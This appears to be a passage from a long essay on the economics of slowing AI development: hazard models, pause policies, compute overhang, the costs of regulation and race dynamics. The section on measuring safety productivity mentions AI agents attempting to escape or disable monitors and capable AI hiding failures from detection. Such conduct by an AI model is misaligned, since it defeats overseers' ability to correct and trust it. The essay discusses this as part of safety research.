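*A*(*t*)/(1 + *t*)².

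If *A* grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If *A* grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total hazard grows without limit, and catastrophe is certain. Laws, testing standards and international agreements are probably like these safeguards, since a tenfold speedup in AI doesn't make legislators and diplomats work ten times faster.

In *AI acceleration*, Faster, please! cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper and concludes that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not go that far. They say their result is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since one reason they want growth is that it brings strict regulation sooner. They also assume that governments respond to danger as well as possible, and accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could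 reverse the result. The wealth effect is also slow. The hazard rate in their simulation takes 25 years to start falling, and AI might reach superintelligence long before greater wealth changed any laws.

In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the politician Andrew Leigh thinks the question is how the composition and governance of growth affect safety, rather than whether growth is good or bad in general. On that view, a government could slow frontier AI while speeding up vaccines.

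A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* objects that if the danger is low now and the peak ahead is very high, it might be safer to stay put. Staying put would be safer for a long time. At 0.1 percent a year, it would take 200 years to accumulate as much hazard as a climb with a total hazard of 0.2. But if people are going to make the climb eventually, waiting adds to the total hazard. A ten-year wait adds 0.01, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the hazard of the climb by at least 5 percent. That is a modest requirement, but a wait in which people learn nothing would not meet it.

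### When speed itself is dangerous

The made-up climb has the same step hazard at any speed, but real steps may be more dangerous when people take them quickly. A team that can test one new model thoroughly may miss the flaws in four that arrive together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by letting the hazard rate depend on speed raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, advancing twice as fast doubles the hazard rate but halves the time, so the total step hazard doesn't change. In general, doubling the speed multiplies it by

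2^(ζ − 1).

If ζ is 2, the total step hazard doubles. The table applies both values of ζ to the climb with a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a step hazard of 0.2 at the 18-month speed.

| Length of the climb | Chance of catastrophe if ζ = 1 | Chance of catastrophe if ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 25% | 39% |
| 18 months | 32% | 32% |
| 36 months | 43% | 37% |
| 72 months | 60% | 54% |

If ζ is 1, the fastest climb is the safest. If ζ is 2, the safest climb takes about 19 months, because a faster one adds more step hazard than it saves in state hazard. If the state hazard were also only a quarter as large, the safest climb would take about 38 months. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in a later version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), accept that the safest growth rate may be limited when hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, but add that it stays above zero as long as there is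 any state hazard.

They also find that a good response by government can make higher speeds safe. Once people are paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1),

where β measures how strongly the hazard responds to sacrifices of consumption, and γ is risk aversion. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, as in their simulation, the limit is 5. But they warn that the formula exaggerates this benefit because it assumes that one safety effort can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works like that, while protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own. AI testing is more like the equipment, since testers have to examine each new model.

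### How long a safety promise takes

Whether extra time makes AI safer depends on safety productivity. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan tries to calculate how high that productivity would have to be. Gan models the transition from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. The AI Futures Project gave an illustrative 75 percent chance of catastrophe for this transition. In Gan's model, an AI company going at full speed uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent to make its AI more capable and 5 percent for safety research, and the transition takes 18 months.

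Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects people from later models as well as the current one. The hazard rate is

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−*S*),

so every 0.69 added to *S* halves both kinds of hazard.

Gan asks whether a government can keep to both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling is a legal cap on the hazard that developers may create in a given period. Gan sets it at 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The deadline requires each level of AI to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, since a rival might have caught up by then.

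Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it 5.84 times. Each halving takes 2.94 months even if the company puts all its computing power into safety, because twenty times the usual share makes researchers learn only 2.7 times as fast. No company could therefore meet the ceiling in less than

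5.84 × 2.94 ≈ 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 30 months, the usual 18 months plus 12 more. If research were less productive, each halving would take longer. At 57% of the productivity Gan assumes, the minimum time is the full 30 months, and at any lower productivity it is impossible to keep both promises under any rule. Even 57% may not be enough, because a company that spent all its computing power on safety would never build the final system.

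### Learning first and building later

Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the company builds no stronger models and uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows the original 18-month path, a year late. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after a year the company has four times as much. It can then keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the other seven-eighths for safety research.

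This policy fulfills both promises if safety productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, some other policy might fulfill both promises, but Gan has not found one. The table compares this version with two that leave customers more.

| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity | Value of services lost over five years |
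|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then give all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then give 40% of computing power to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |
| Learn for 12 months, then give the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |

Under the first policy, customers get nothing for 30 months but lose only 13 percent of the five-year value, because services improve so quickly that most of the value comes near the end. Under the other two policies, customers still lose about half the value of the first two years. In the model, the company's computing power keeps doubling even while it earns nothing. A real company buys chips with money from customers and investors, so it would probably have fewer chips after a year without sales, unless a government paid for them.

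A milder policy would move computing power from customers to safety research and let AI advance at full speed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that if the company does much of this research early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. In the model, extra safety research can remove about a third or more of the risk without any delay, but a year's delay spent on safety removes far more.

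A monthly ceiling alone does not make the total risk low. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, it would add up to 0.0492 × 30 ≈ 1.48, and the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay carries much less total risk because the hazard approaches the ceiling only towards the end. A legislature that cares about total risk should probably cap the total hazard over the whole period as well as the hazard in each month.

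### The guesses behind Gan's numbers

The 18 months, the 75 percent, the three companies and the year's lead are all judgments by the AI Futures Project, as Gan says plainly, so none of these results is a measurement. The figure for how productive safety research is comes from another of the project's judgments, that the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 40 percent if companies had to make a convincing safety case. Gan treats this rule as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to give 40 percent, each month of research at the usual share of computing power would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

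The conclusion depends on the project's guess of 40 percent, and nobody has the evidence to say whether 55 percent would be a better guess. With 55 percent, the same method would give a productivity a little over half as high. The minimum time to meet the same ceiling would rise from 17.2 months to about 25, and learn-then-replay would no longer stay below that ceiling.

The minimum time depends less on how dangerous AI is, because halving the hazard takes the same time however large it is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, the hazard would be about a fifth as large, but with the same ceiling and productivity, the minimum would fall only to about 10.5 months.

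Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from a weak model protects people just as well from a much stronger one. If half of that knowledge became useless during the climb, learn-then-replay would need more than the assumed productivity. A slower climb would make the promises easier to keep, but customers would lose more services. If the climb took 36 months at full speed, learn-then-replay would need only 59 percent of the assumed productivity, and customers would lose 43 percent of five years' services.

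### When to slow down

A month's pause early in the climb is worth more than one near the end. In Gan's model, it lowers the total hazard by roughly

*m* × *H* − *w*,

where *m* is the safety knowledge people gain during the month, *H* is the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the state hazard of waiting. At the start, with the usual amount of safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117. After about month 16 it is negative, because the current model is already dangerous to keep running and there is little hazard left for new knowledge to reduce.

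This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to move fast and pause late, which relies on research becoming more productive as AI improves. Gan tests the idea with a 12-month pause in which the company moves the computing power used for capability research to safety. Even if research becomes three times as productive as AI improves, pausing at the start is still best. The best date moves to about month 9 only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless, and the later pause then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 30 percent. Bostrom's advice therefore depends a good deal on how well lessons from one model carry over to the next.

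Slowing AI development can also raise the total risk. One rule would limit capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power and reserve 25 percent for safety research, which would lengthen the rise in AI capability from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another rule, which would make companies use older models for their research, would raise the chance by 16.8 points because it slows progress most near the end, when waiting is most dangerous.

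Gan also compares the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. The limit on capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe in every case, by 15 to 71 points, and a year's pause spent mostly on safety lowers it by 21 to 68. The effect of the rule about older models ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall. Together, these results support early safety work better than any single result, because they don't depend on one guess about how productive safety research is. But all ten cases rely on the same judgments about the danger, and all assume that safety research does some good.

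### Unused computing power after a pause

Opponents of a pause object that factories would keep making chips during it. When the pause ended, companies could use all of those chips at once, and AI might advance faster than anyone could check it. People call this stock of unused computing power a compute overhang. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire, and the AI Futures Project warns that it could make AI progress very fast once an international agreement ended.

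Gan examines the overhang by assuming that nobody learns anything during a pause. A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the total hazard, because the first model is not very dangerous. The company then has four times as much computing power and advances so quickly that it finishes only about five months late. It spends less time with the most dangerous models, which subtracts 0.201 from the hazard. Overall, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent. If the pause begins after about month 13, the risk rises instead, because the company keeps a much more dangerous model running for a year.

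In this model the overhang makes an early pause safer, whereas opponents fear that it makes one more dangerous. But Gan assumes that ζ is 1, meaning that a step is no more dangerous when a company takes it quickly. If ζ were 2, the faster progress would, by a rough calculation, add about 0.3 of step hazard, which would more than cancel the benefit. Rushed testing seems likely to be much worse than careful testing, and if it is, opponents are right to worry.

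A government could prevent the leap by limiting how fast companies may advance after a pause, as learn-then-replay does. Companies could then use the extra chips for safety research or to serve customers. But the government would have to enforce this limit just when companies were most eager to catch up, so a pause with no plan for its end is a bad idea.

### How to measure safety productivity

Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard of catastrophe. Researchers can't count catastrophes to find out, but they could count smaller failures, such as attempts by AI agents to escape or disable a monitor. Suppose a company records 80 such attempts in a million hours of use, does a year of safety research with the usual share of its computing power, and then records 20 in the next million hours. The rate has halved twice in a year, or once every six months. Gan's figure implies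 a halving every eight months, so this research would be about a third more productive than Gan assumes.

With so few incidents, the true improvement could be much smaller, perhaps a factor of about 2.4 instead of 4. That would mean a halving about every nine months and a productivity of about 0.87 times Gan's value. A government that wants to guarantee a ceiling should use 0.87, because it has to plan for the lowest productivity it cannot rule out. Better data would let it promise the same safety at a lower cost to customers.

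Researchers would also have to measure how much of the protection carries over to stronger models. If the methods halved one model's rate of attempts twice but halve the next model's only once, from 200 to 100, half of the protection has been lost. The separate audits by Kutasov and colleagues showed that good scores on familiar tests are not enough.

An experiment could give answers faster than waiting for incidents. Researchers could train the same hidden flaw into several copies of a model, then give separate teams different amounts of time and computing power to find and remove it. The results would show how much an extra month helped, and whether more computing power could substitute for more time. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether safety research was becoming more productive, as Amodei believes.

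These measurements could still mislead. Research might remove the failures that are easy to detect and leave those that a capable AI hides, so recorded incidents might fall only because models had become better at avoiding detection. A company's safety research is also hard to measure. Gan notes that it is difficult to distinguish from capability research and can itself advance capabilities.

Unidentified risks are even harder to assess, because researchers can count only the failures they can recognize. If people learn nothing about such a risk while they wait, slower development only prolongs exposure to the state hazard, meaning the danger that accumulates the longer a situation lasts.

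## What regulation costs in innovation

Even if slower development makes AI safer, it will hold back some innovation, and a legislature needs at least a rough idea of how much. A law can prevent some inventions, delay others, or lead researchers to invent something else. A patient who waits two years for a new drug loses two years of treatment, but if nobody ever develops the drug, every later patient loses it too. If the same researchers develop a safer drug instead, patients may lose nothing. Economists have measured these effects mainly in ordinary industries, where they can compare companies that had to follow a rule with companies that did not.

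### French companies with 49 employees

French labour law becomes much more demanding when a company reaches 50 employees. The company must set up a works council, which represents the staff, and give it a budget of at least 0.3 percent of the payroll. It must also create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. These requirements give a company with 49 employees a reason not to invent, because successful inventions make companies grow.

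*The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) looks for this effect in the tax and patent records of 182,347 French companies from 1994 to 2007. Larger companies were generally more likely to have patents, but the share with patents dropped suddenly just below 50 employees. The paper also studies exporters whose foreign markets grew for reasons outside their control. A 10 percent larger market raised patenting by about 1.1 percent on average, but companies with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. This second test is more convincing. Companies just below the threshold might have fewer patents for some unrelated reason, but it is hard to see why that reason would also make them respond less to a growing market.

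To estimate the national loss, Aghion and colleagues treat the rules as a tax τ on the profits of companies above the threshold. Patents increase with size more slowly above the threshold than below it, and in their model the ratio of the two slopes is

(1 − τ)² = 0.949,

which makes the tax about 2.6 percent. The model then implies that the rules reduce innovation in France by 5.7 percent and annual growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent. These figures are uncertain. When the economists allowed for sampling error, the middle half of their estimates ran from about 1 percent to 10.5 percent. For manufacturers that export, which innovate more than other companies, the estimated loss was about 15 percent.

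If the rules reduced annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point, output after 35 years would be about 3.4 percent lower than without them, roughly as if the economy had stopped growing for two years and then continued at its old rate. A small permanent burden on every company can therefore cost more than a severe but temporary one. For example, paperwork for every business that uses AI might eventually cost more than a two-year slowdown at a few frontier companies.

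The French rules also changed what companies invented. Companies patented fewer small improvements but no fewer radical inventions. A company that is going to cross the 50-employee threshold anyway wants an invention big enough to take it well past that size. Companies also turned towards inventions that save labour.

Other studies of labour law have reached different results. Aghion and colleagues cite research finding that stronger protection against dismissal increased innovation in American states, perhaps because employers could no longer keep the rewards of an invention for themselves by threatening to dismiss the inventor. They also cite a study of multinational companies in which employment protection reduced radical innovation but not small improvements, the opposite of their own finding. The effect evidently depends on the rule, so the 5.7 percent figure can't be assumed to hold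 for a law about AI.

### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer comparison because it governs software. App developers had to protect users' data, let people see and erase it, and get consent for some uses of it, such as targeted advertising. These rules raised developers' costs and reduced what some could earn.

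In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the EU's data protection law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2 percent. The economists estimate that in the long run the law will reduce consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32 percent.

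The estimated loss is so large because developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. Suppose developers would have launched 100 apps, and five would have become very popular. If the developers knew which five, a costly new rule would make them drop only weak ones. If they had no idea, a rule that removed 47 of the apps would on average remove two or three of the popular ones. The data fit the second case much better, since the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps.

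However, Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store around the same time. The number of apps there started to fall abruptly in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, whose developers had to obey the same law, had about the same number of apps through the first half of the year and lost only about 3 percent in the following quarter. Google's removals therefore probably explain a good part of the disappearances, and they may have discouraged some new apps too.

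Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019 and found that one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law's new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey could not reach developers who had given up altogether, so it may understate the loss. Apps also became less intrusive, as the law intended, although they had already been moving that way.

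### Rules for medical research

Even a rule that only requires disclosure may affect research. In 2000 the United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of medical trials. *How does ClinicalTrials.gov Impact Company Innovation?* (2024) compares companies by how much of their research was clinical. Before the register opened, this share made no significant difference to their patent applications. Afterwards, applications fell sharply at the companies that did more clinical research, though less at larger ones. This supports the fear that regulation favours big companies. But the fall in patents may exaggerate the loss, and patent counts leave out the lives that a public register can save by stopping companies from hiding trials that went badly.

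Regulation may help innovation up to a point. *The Impact of US Medical Product Regulatory Complexity on Innovation* (2022) offers preliminary evidence that innovation accelerated at first as the rules became more complex, but that the relationship later reversed. This is plausible, since a company can plan its research better when it knows what a regulator will require, but may spend its money on lawyers if the requirements run to thousands of pages. However, complexity and innovation can both grow because a field is growing, so it is hard to tell whether either caused the other.

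### What AI laws have cost

AI laws are too new for studies with as many years of data as the French one. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a supplier of a typical high-risk system, costing about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having its compliance verified, or between 5 and 9 percent of the system's price in total. The Commission was forecasting the cost of its own proposal, before anyone had to comply with it. The estimate covered products such as software that sorts job applications, and a frontier developer could easily afford such sums.

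Companies have also released AI products later in Europe than elsewhere. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 and to users in the European Union in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later, blaming the delay on the EU's competition rules. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, and restored it four weeks later with clearer information about how it used people's data.

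These delays came from privacy and competition law rather than the AI Act, and companies may exaggerate how much a law they dislike is to blame. Europeans lost some months of use, but research continued because the companies were still developing AI for everyone else. If a law slowed frontier development, Americans and Europeans would both wait for the next model, and nobody could see what they were missing by looking at another country.

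### From ordinary companies to frontier developers

The French study measures a burden on thousands of small and medium-sized companies, and the GDPR study a burden on a huge number of app developers. Most of them had little money to spare, and a modest extra cost led many to drop a project or never start one. Pacing would affect perhaps a handful of companies with enormous revenues. They could easily afford a works council or a privacy lawyer, but a speed limit would make them wait to build something, however much they could earn from it.

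Few companies would have to slow down, but a delay at one developer also delays the thousands of businesses that build on its models, so counting only the regulated companies would badly understate the loss. In Gan's simulations of such policies, customers lose between 4 and 13 percent of five years' services. These simulations come closer to measuring the effects of a slowdown, but they rest on assumptions rather than on observed companies.

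The French finding that radical inventions survived regulation is not reassuring about AI either. A company in France could invent something valuable enough to justify the burden, but a law aimed at frontier AI would restrict the biggest advances first. If anything, it would delay breakthroughs and spare small improvements to existing models.

One French result carries over quite well. If a law applies in full to every model trained with computing power above a set limit, some developers will stop just below it, like the companies with 49 employees. This was pure waste in France, where nobody wanted small companies to stay small, but with dangerous models it may be what the legislature intended. If the limit is badly placed, though, harmless models will bunch below it too, and developers may look for ways to make a model dangerous without using more computing power. Legislators could reduce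 the bunching by making the duties grow gradually with a model's capabilities.

### Innovation in a different direction

A restriction on one kind of technology often makes another kind more profitable. When governments agreed to phase out CFCs, chemical companies had a reason to develop replacements, and refrigerators remained available. American limits on car exhaust in the 1970s made carmakers adopt the catalytic converter. Counting only the abandoned products would make both rules look like a loss for innovation. The new technology isn't always safe, though. Many CFC replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well.

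Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive, argues in *The Dual Imperative* (2024) that the choice between innovation and regulation is a false one. Containing catastrophic risks will require inventions beyond today's models, he says, and regulation can create the incentive to look for them. If a developer had to show that its current model had no hidden goals before training the next one, interpretability research would become profitable, because the company with the best methods could start training first, though a badly chosen test would redirect research towards passing the test. Carvão describes how regulation could work but does not measure its effects so far.

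Geoff Ralston, who once ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wants developers to stop work on AI that rapidly improves itself. In *Stop!* (2026) he accepts that this may cause short-term economic pain, but he argues that companies could work on specialized models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also argues that they could spread the benefits of existing models, which he thinks have only begun to reach people. These alternatives would make up for much of the lost innovation if medicine is held back mainly by a shortage of good specialized tools or of hospitals that use them, but much less of it if curing ageing requires a general intelligence, as Bostrom's case for speed more or less assumes.

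Regulation might also increase demand by making people trust a technology. Passengers board aircraft without inspecting the engines because they expect a regulator to have done so. Michael Frank, who fears overregulation, argues similarly in a CSIS essay that if people see the government working to prevent AI catastrophes, they will have the confidence needed for further progress. The GDPR study offers little support for this. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the privacy law will reduce total app use by 30.6 percent in the long run, so any increase in trust was too small to make up for the missing apps. But few people stop using a flashlight app because it might read their contacts, and trust probably matters more to a hospital deciding whether to let an AI system prescribe drugs.

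### Whether a pause would become permanent

Delaying AI would sacrifice far more innovation if the delay never ended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (30 November 2026), the pseudonymous writer wolajacy argues that a government pause now would never end. According to wolajacy, only two forces drive AI progress. One is Moore's law, the long-running tendency of chips to hold about twice as many circuits every two years. The other is rising investment, which depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment. A pause would break that momentum and scare investors, and the boom would be hard to restart. wolajacy concludes that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little money or progress, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

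Katja Grace had taken the opposite view twenty days earlier, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks that if people stopped AI development, they would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time. She compares those who worry about this to a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out for fear of never being warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, future people will remember it and can decide for themselves. She also calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of doing too little. But she finds the fear of a permanent stop so strange that she admits she may be missing something.

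Investment could fall a long way. Companies have borrowed to build data centres on the expectation of ever better models, and some might fail if those models did not arrive. But even on wolajacy's premises, the result is more likely to be a long delay, perhaps of ten or twenty years, than a permanent stop. Suppose that spending on AI chips fell by 90 percent and never recovered. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, companies could afford as much computing power as before after about 6.6 years, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings. Progress would be slower after that, and chips might improve more slowly without AI companies' money.

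A shorter and more predictable slowdown should deter investors less. An investor who wants a return of 10 percent a year values a dollar of profit about 9 percent less if it arrives a year later, and about 17 percent less if two years later. Losses of that size would stop the weakest projects but not most of the investment boom. An open-ended pause is much worse for investors, because they cannot work out what future profits are worth.

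The fear of an AI winter also conflicts with the fear of a compute overhang. If investors stop buying chips during a pause, no large stock will build up, and if they keep buying, developers will have what they need to restart. Opponents can fairly say that a pause might cause either problem, but they should not add the two dangers together as if both would happen.

History partly supports both sides. AI has been through several winters that no government ordered, and Carvão dates the latest recovery to about 2008 to 2010. Molecular biologists stopped some of their recombinant DNA work in 1974, met in California in February 1975 to decide how to continue, and soon had rules that let them do so. But American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades. The United States also banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and a president didn't order regulators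 to lift the ban until more than fifty years later.

These cases seem to differ in how many people pushed for a restart. The biologists wanted to return to their laboratories and had already set a date to discuss it, whereas few people campaigned for a strep A vaccine or could have afforded a supersonic ticket. AI has rich companies, governments that want military power, and many users who want better models. This makes Grace's view more plausible than wolajacy's, though a frightening accident could turn the public against AI, as accidents turned many people against nuclear power.

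A company could also design its pause to be easy to end. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a pause in which the company stops training frontier models but starts again if its example does not lead others to pause. Meanwhile, it moves its researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. The company would then keep the staff and customers it needed to resume, so even a long pause need not cause the collapse that wolajacy expects. Irving concedes that the decision to resume would depend on ambiguous evidence, which companies are not used to acting on.

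Whether the stakes of too much regulation are minuscule depends on how much AI would improve people's lives. In Jones's model, with risk aversion of 2, a planner would accept up to a 29 percent chance of extinction rather than do without an AI that halved the death rate. A 5 percent chance that a pause becomes permanent would then be about as bad as adding 1.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If AI only made people richer, the planner would accept at most a 4.9 percent chance of extinction, and the same chance of a permanent pause would be about as bad as adding 0.25 points. Leaving aside the benefits lost during the delay itself, a pause that removed two points of extinction risk would be worth it in both cases. If the chance of permanence were 10 percent, the planner would refuse that pause if AI halved the death rate, because the chance of losing AI permanently would be about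 as bad as adding 2.9 points, but would still accept it if AI only made people richer.

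## Whether a slowdown can survive competition

A country that slows AI may gain nothing if other countries carry on. Opponents argue that a less careful rival would take the lead and build the same dangerous systems a little later. The careful country would have given up innovation and military power without making the world safer. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins."

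### A game between two countries

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the problem as a game. Each of two countries either pauses its most advanced AI work or advances. A country that avoids catastrophe gets 1 unit for surviving and up to 4 more for controlling the technology. If only one country advances, it gets all 4, and otherwise they get 2 each. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A catastrophe destroys everything of value in both countries. Gan sets its probability at 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. A country that advances alone can therefore expect

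0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

The table gives Gan's payoffs, followed by two versions in which advancing is more dangerous.

| What the countries do | Gan's risks (20% if one advances, 40% if both do) | Higher risks (40% and 50%) | Highest risks (50% and 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each | 2.5 each | 2.5 each |
| One advances, the other pauses | 3.2 and 0.6 | 2.2 and 0.4 | 1.7 and 0.3 |
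| Both advance | 1.0 each | 0.7 each | 0.1 each |

With Gan's risks, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If the rival pauses, advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the rival advances, it yields 1.0 instead of 0.6. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both could have had 2.5 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it supports the race objection even though a catastrophe would ruin both sides.

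With the higher risks, a country no longer gains by breaking a mutual pause, because its payoff would fall from 2.5 to 2.2. But if it expects its rival to advance, it should advance too, so the countries need good reasons to trust each other more than they need punishments. With the highest risks, each country should pause even if the other doesn't.

If everything else stays the same, a country no longer benefits from cheating on a pause once the risk from one country's advance passes 34 percent. That threshold is higher than most forecasters' estimates of the danger, but it follows from assuming that control is worth four times as much as survival, and Gan says no evidence guides those two values. If control were worth only as much as survival, both countries should pause even at Gan's original risks. The race objection therefore depends heavily on how much political leaders want to win.

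### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how bad a catastrophe must be for two self-interested countries to keep to a moratorium on superintelligence. If the winner raced, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both countries. A country that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down, but it may still finish first.

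Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs *C*. If the rival pauses, a country should pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *q* − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and *q* is the chance that this country loses when both make the same choice. For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race with a σ of 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6. A loser gets 0, so a government would keep to the moratorium if it thought the drop from defeat to catastrophe was at least 1.6 times as bad as the drop from victory to defeat. For it to pause while the rival raced, *C* would have to be at least about 8.9.

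Most people would surely put extinction above the first threshold. A government might still race if it did not believe the risk was as high as 15 percent. At a 5 percent risk, the first threshold rises to about 2.9, even though a country then gains less speed by racing in the model.

A large lead makes restraint easier for the leader and harder for the follower. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice. The leader should then pause once *C* reaches about 1.4, even if the follower races. But the follower should race until *C* reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races to take advantage, which is the outcome opponents of a slowdown fear.

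Governments act on the danger they perceive, so the paper also presents signs that perceived *C* is rising. Besides the open letters of 2023, it cites polls in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity and 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. It also cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* adds a Pew poll from February 2026, in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly.

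These are reasonable signs of public concern, but weak evidence about what governments would sacrifice. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and nearly all the polls are American. Leaders may also care more about losing a race than voters do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

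### Racing when winning is worth less than nothing

Companies can have a reason to race even when they expect to be worse off for winning. Suppose that a company would gain 10 from being first to build a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. There is a 20 percent chance that it causes a catastrophe, which would cost the company 100. Winning is then worth

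0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.

If a rival would otherwise build an equally dangerous AGI, losing has a payoff of −20, so the company races. Making the catastrophe ten times worse changes neither company's decision, because the expected harm is the same whoever wins and so cancels out of the comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds the same cancellation in its model and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter racing.

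Slowing down leaves the danger unchanged only if the rival is just as dangerous and will go ahead regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the second assumption. They argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain. If holding back makes a rival hold back too, it reduces the danger.

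*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how companies divide limited resources between safety and speed, which raises their chance of being first. When more companies split the same total resources, they devote a larger share to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. The model also has a critical market size, above which companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In smaller markets, they expect to gain from building it.

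In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another. The economists find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. Mergers would be risky because they would leave fewer companies in control of AI, which a small group could use to seize power. But the model supports a modest reply to the race objection, which is that governments can change how carefully companies race even if they cannot end the race.

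### How long the leader could wait

The case for waiting is stronger if the leader has time to spare. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Stanford's 2026 AI Index suggests a smaller gap. It put the best American models only 2.7 percent ahead, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. But a lead in test scores is hard to convert into months, and a country can nearly match today's models without being close to building the next ones.

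It seems odd that a country six months behind would need a year to catch up. Gan explains that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. As it draws level, there is less to learn, and it has to rely on its own slower research. If *u* is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own when the leader stops, the time it needs is its original lag multiplied by

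(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

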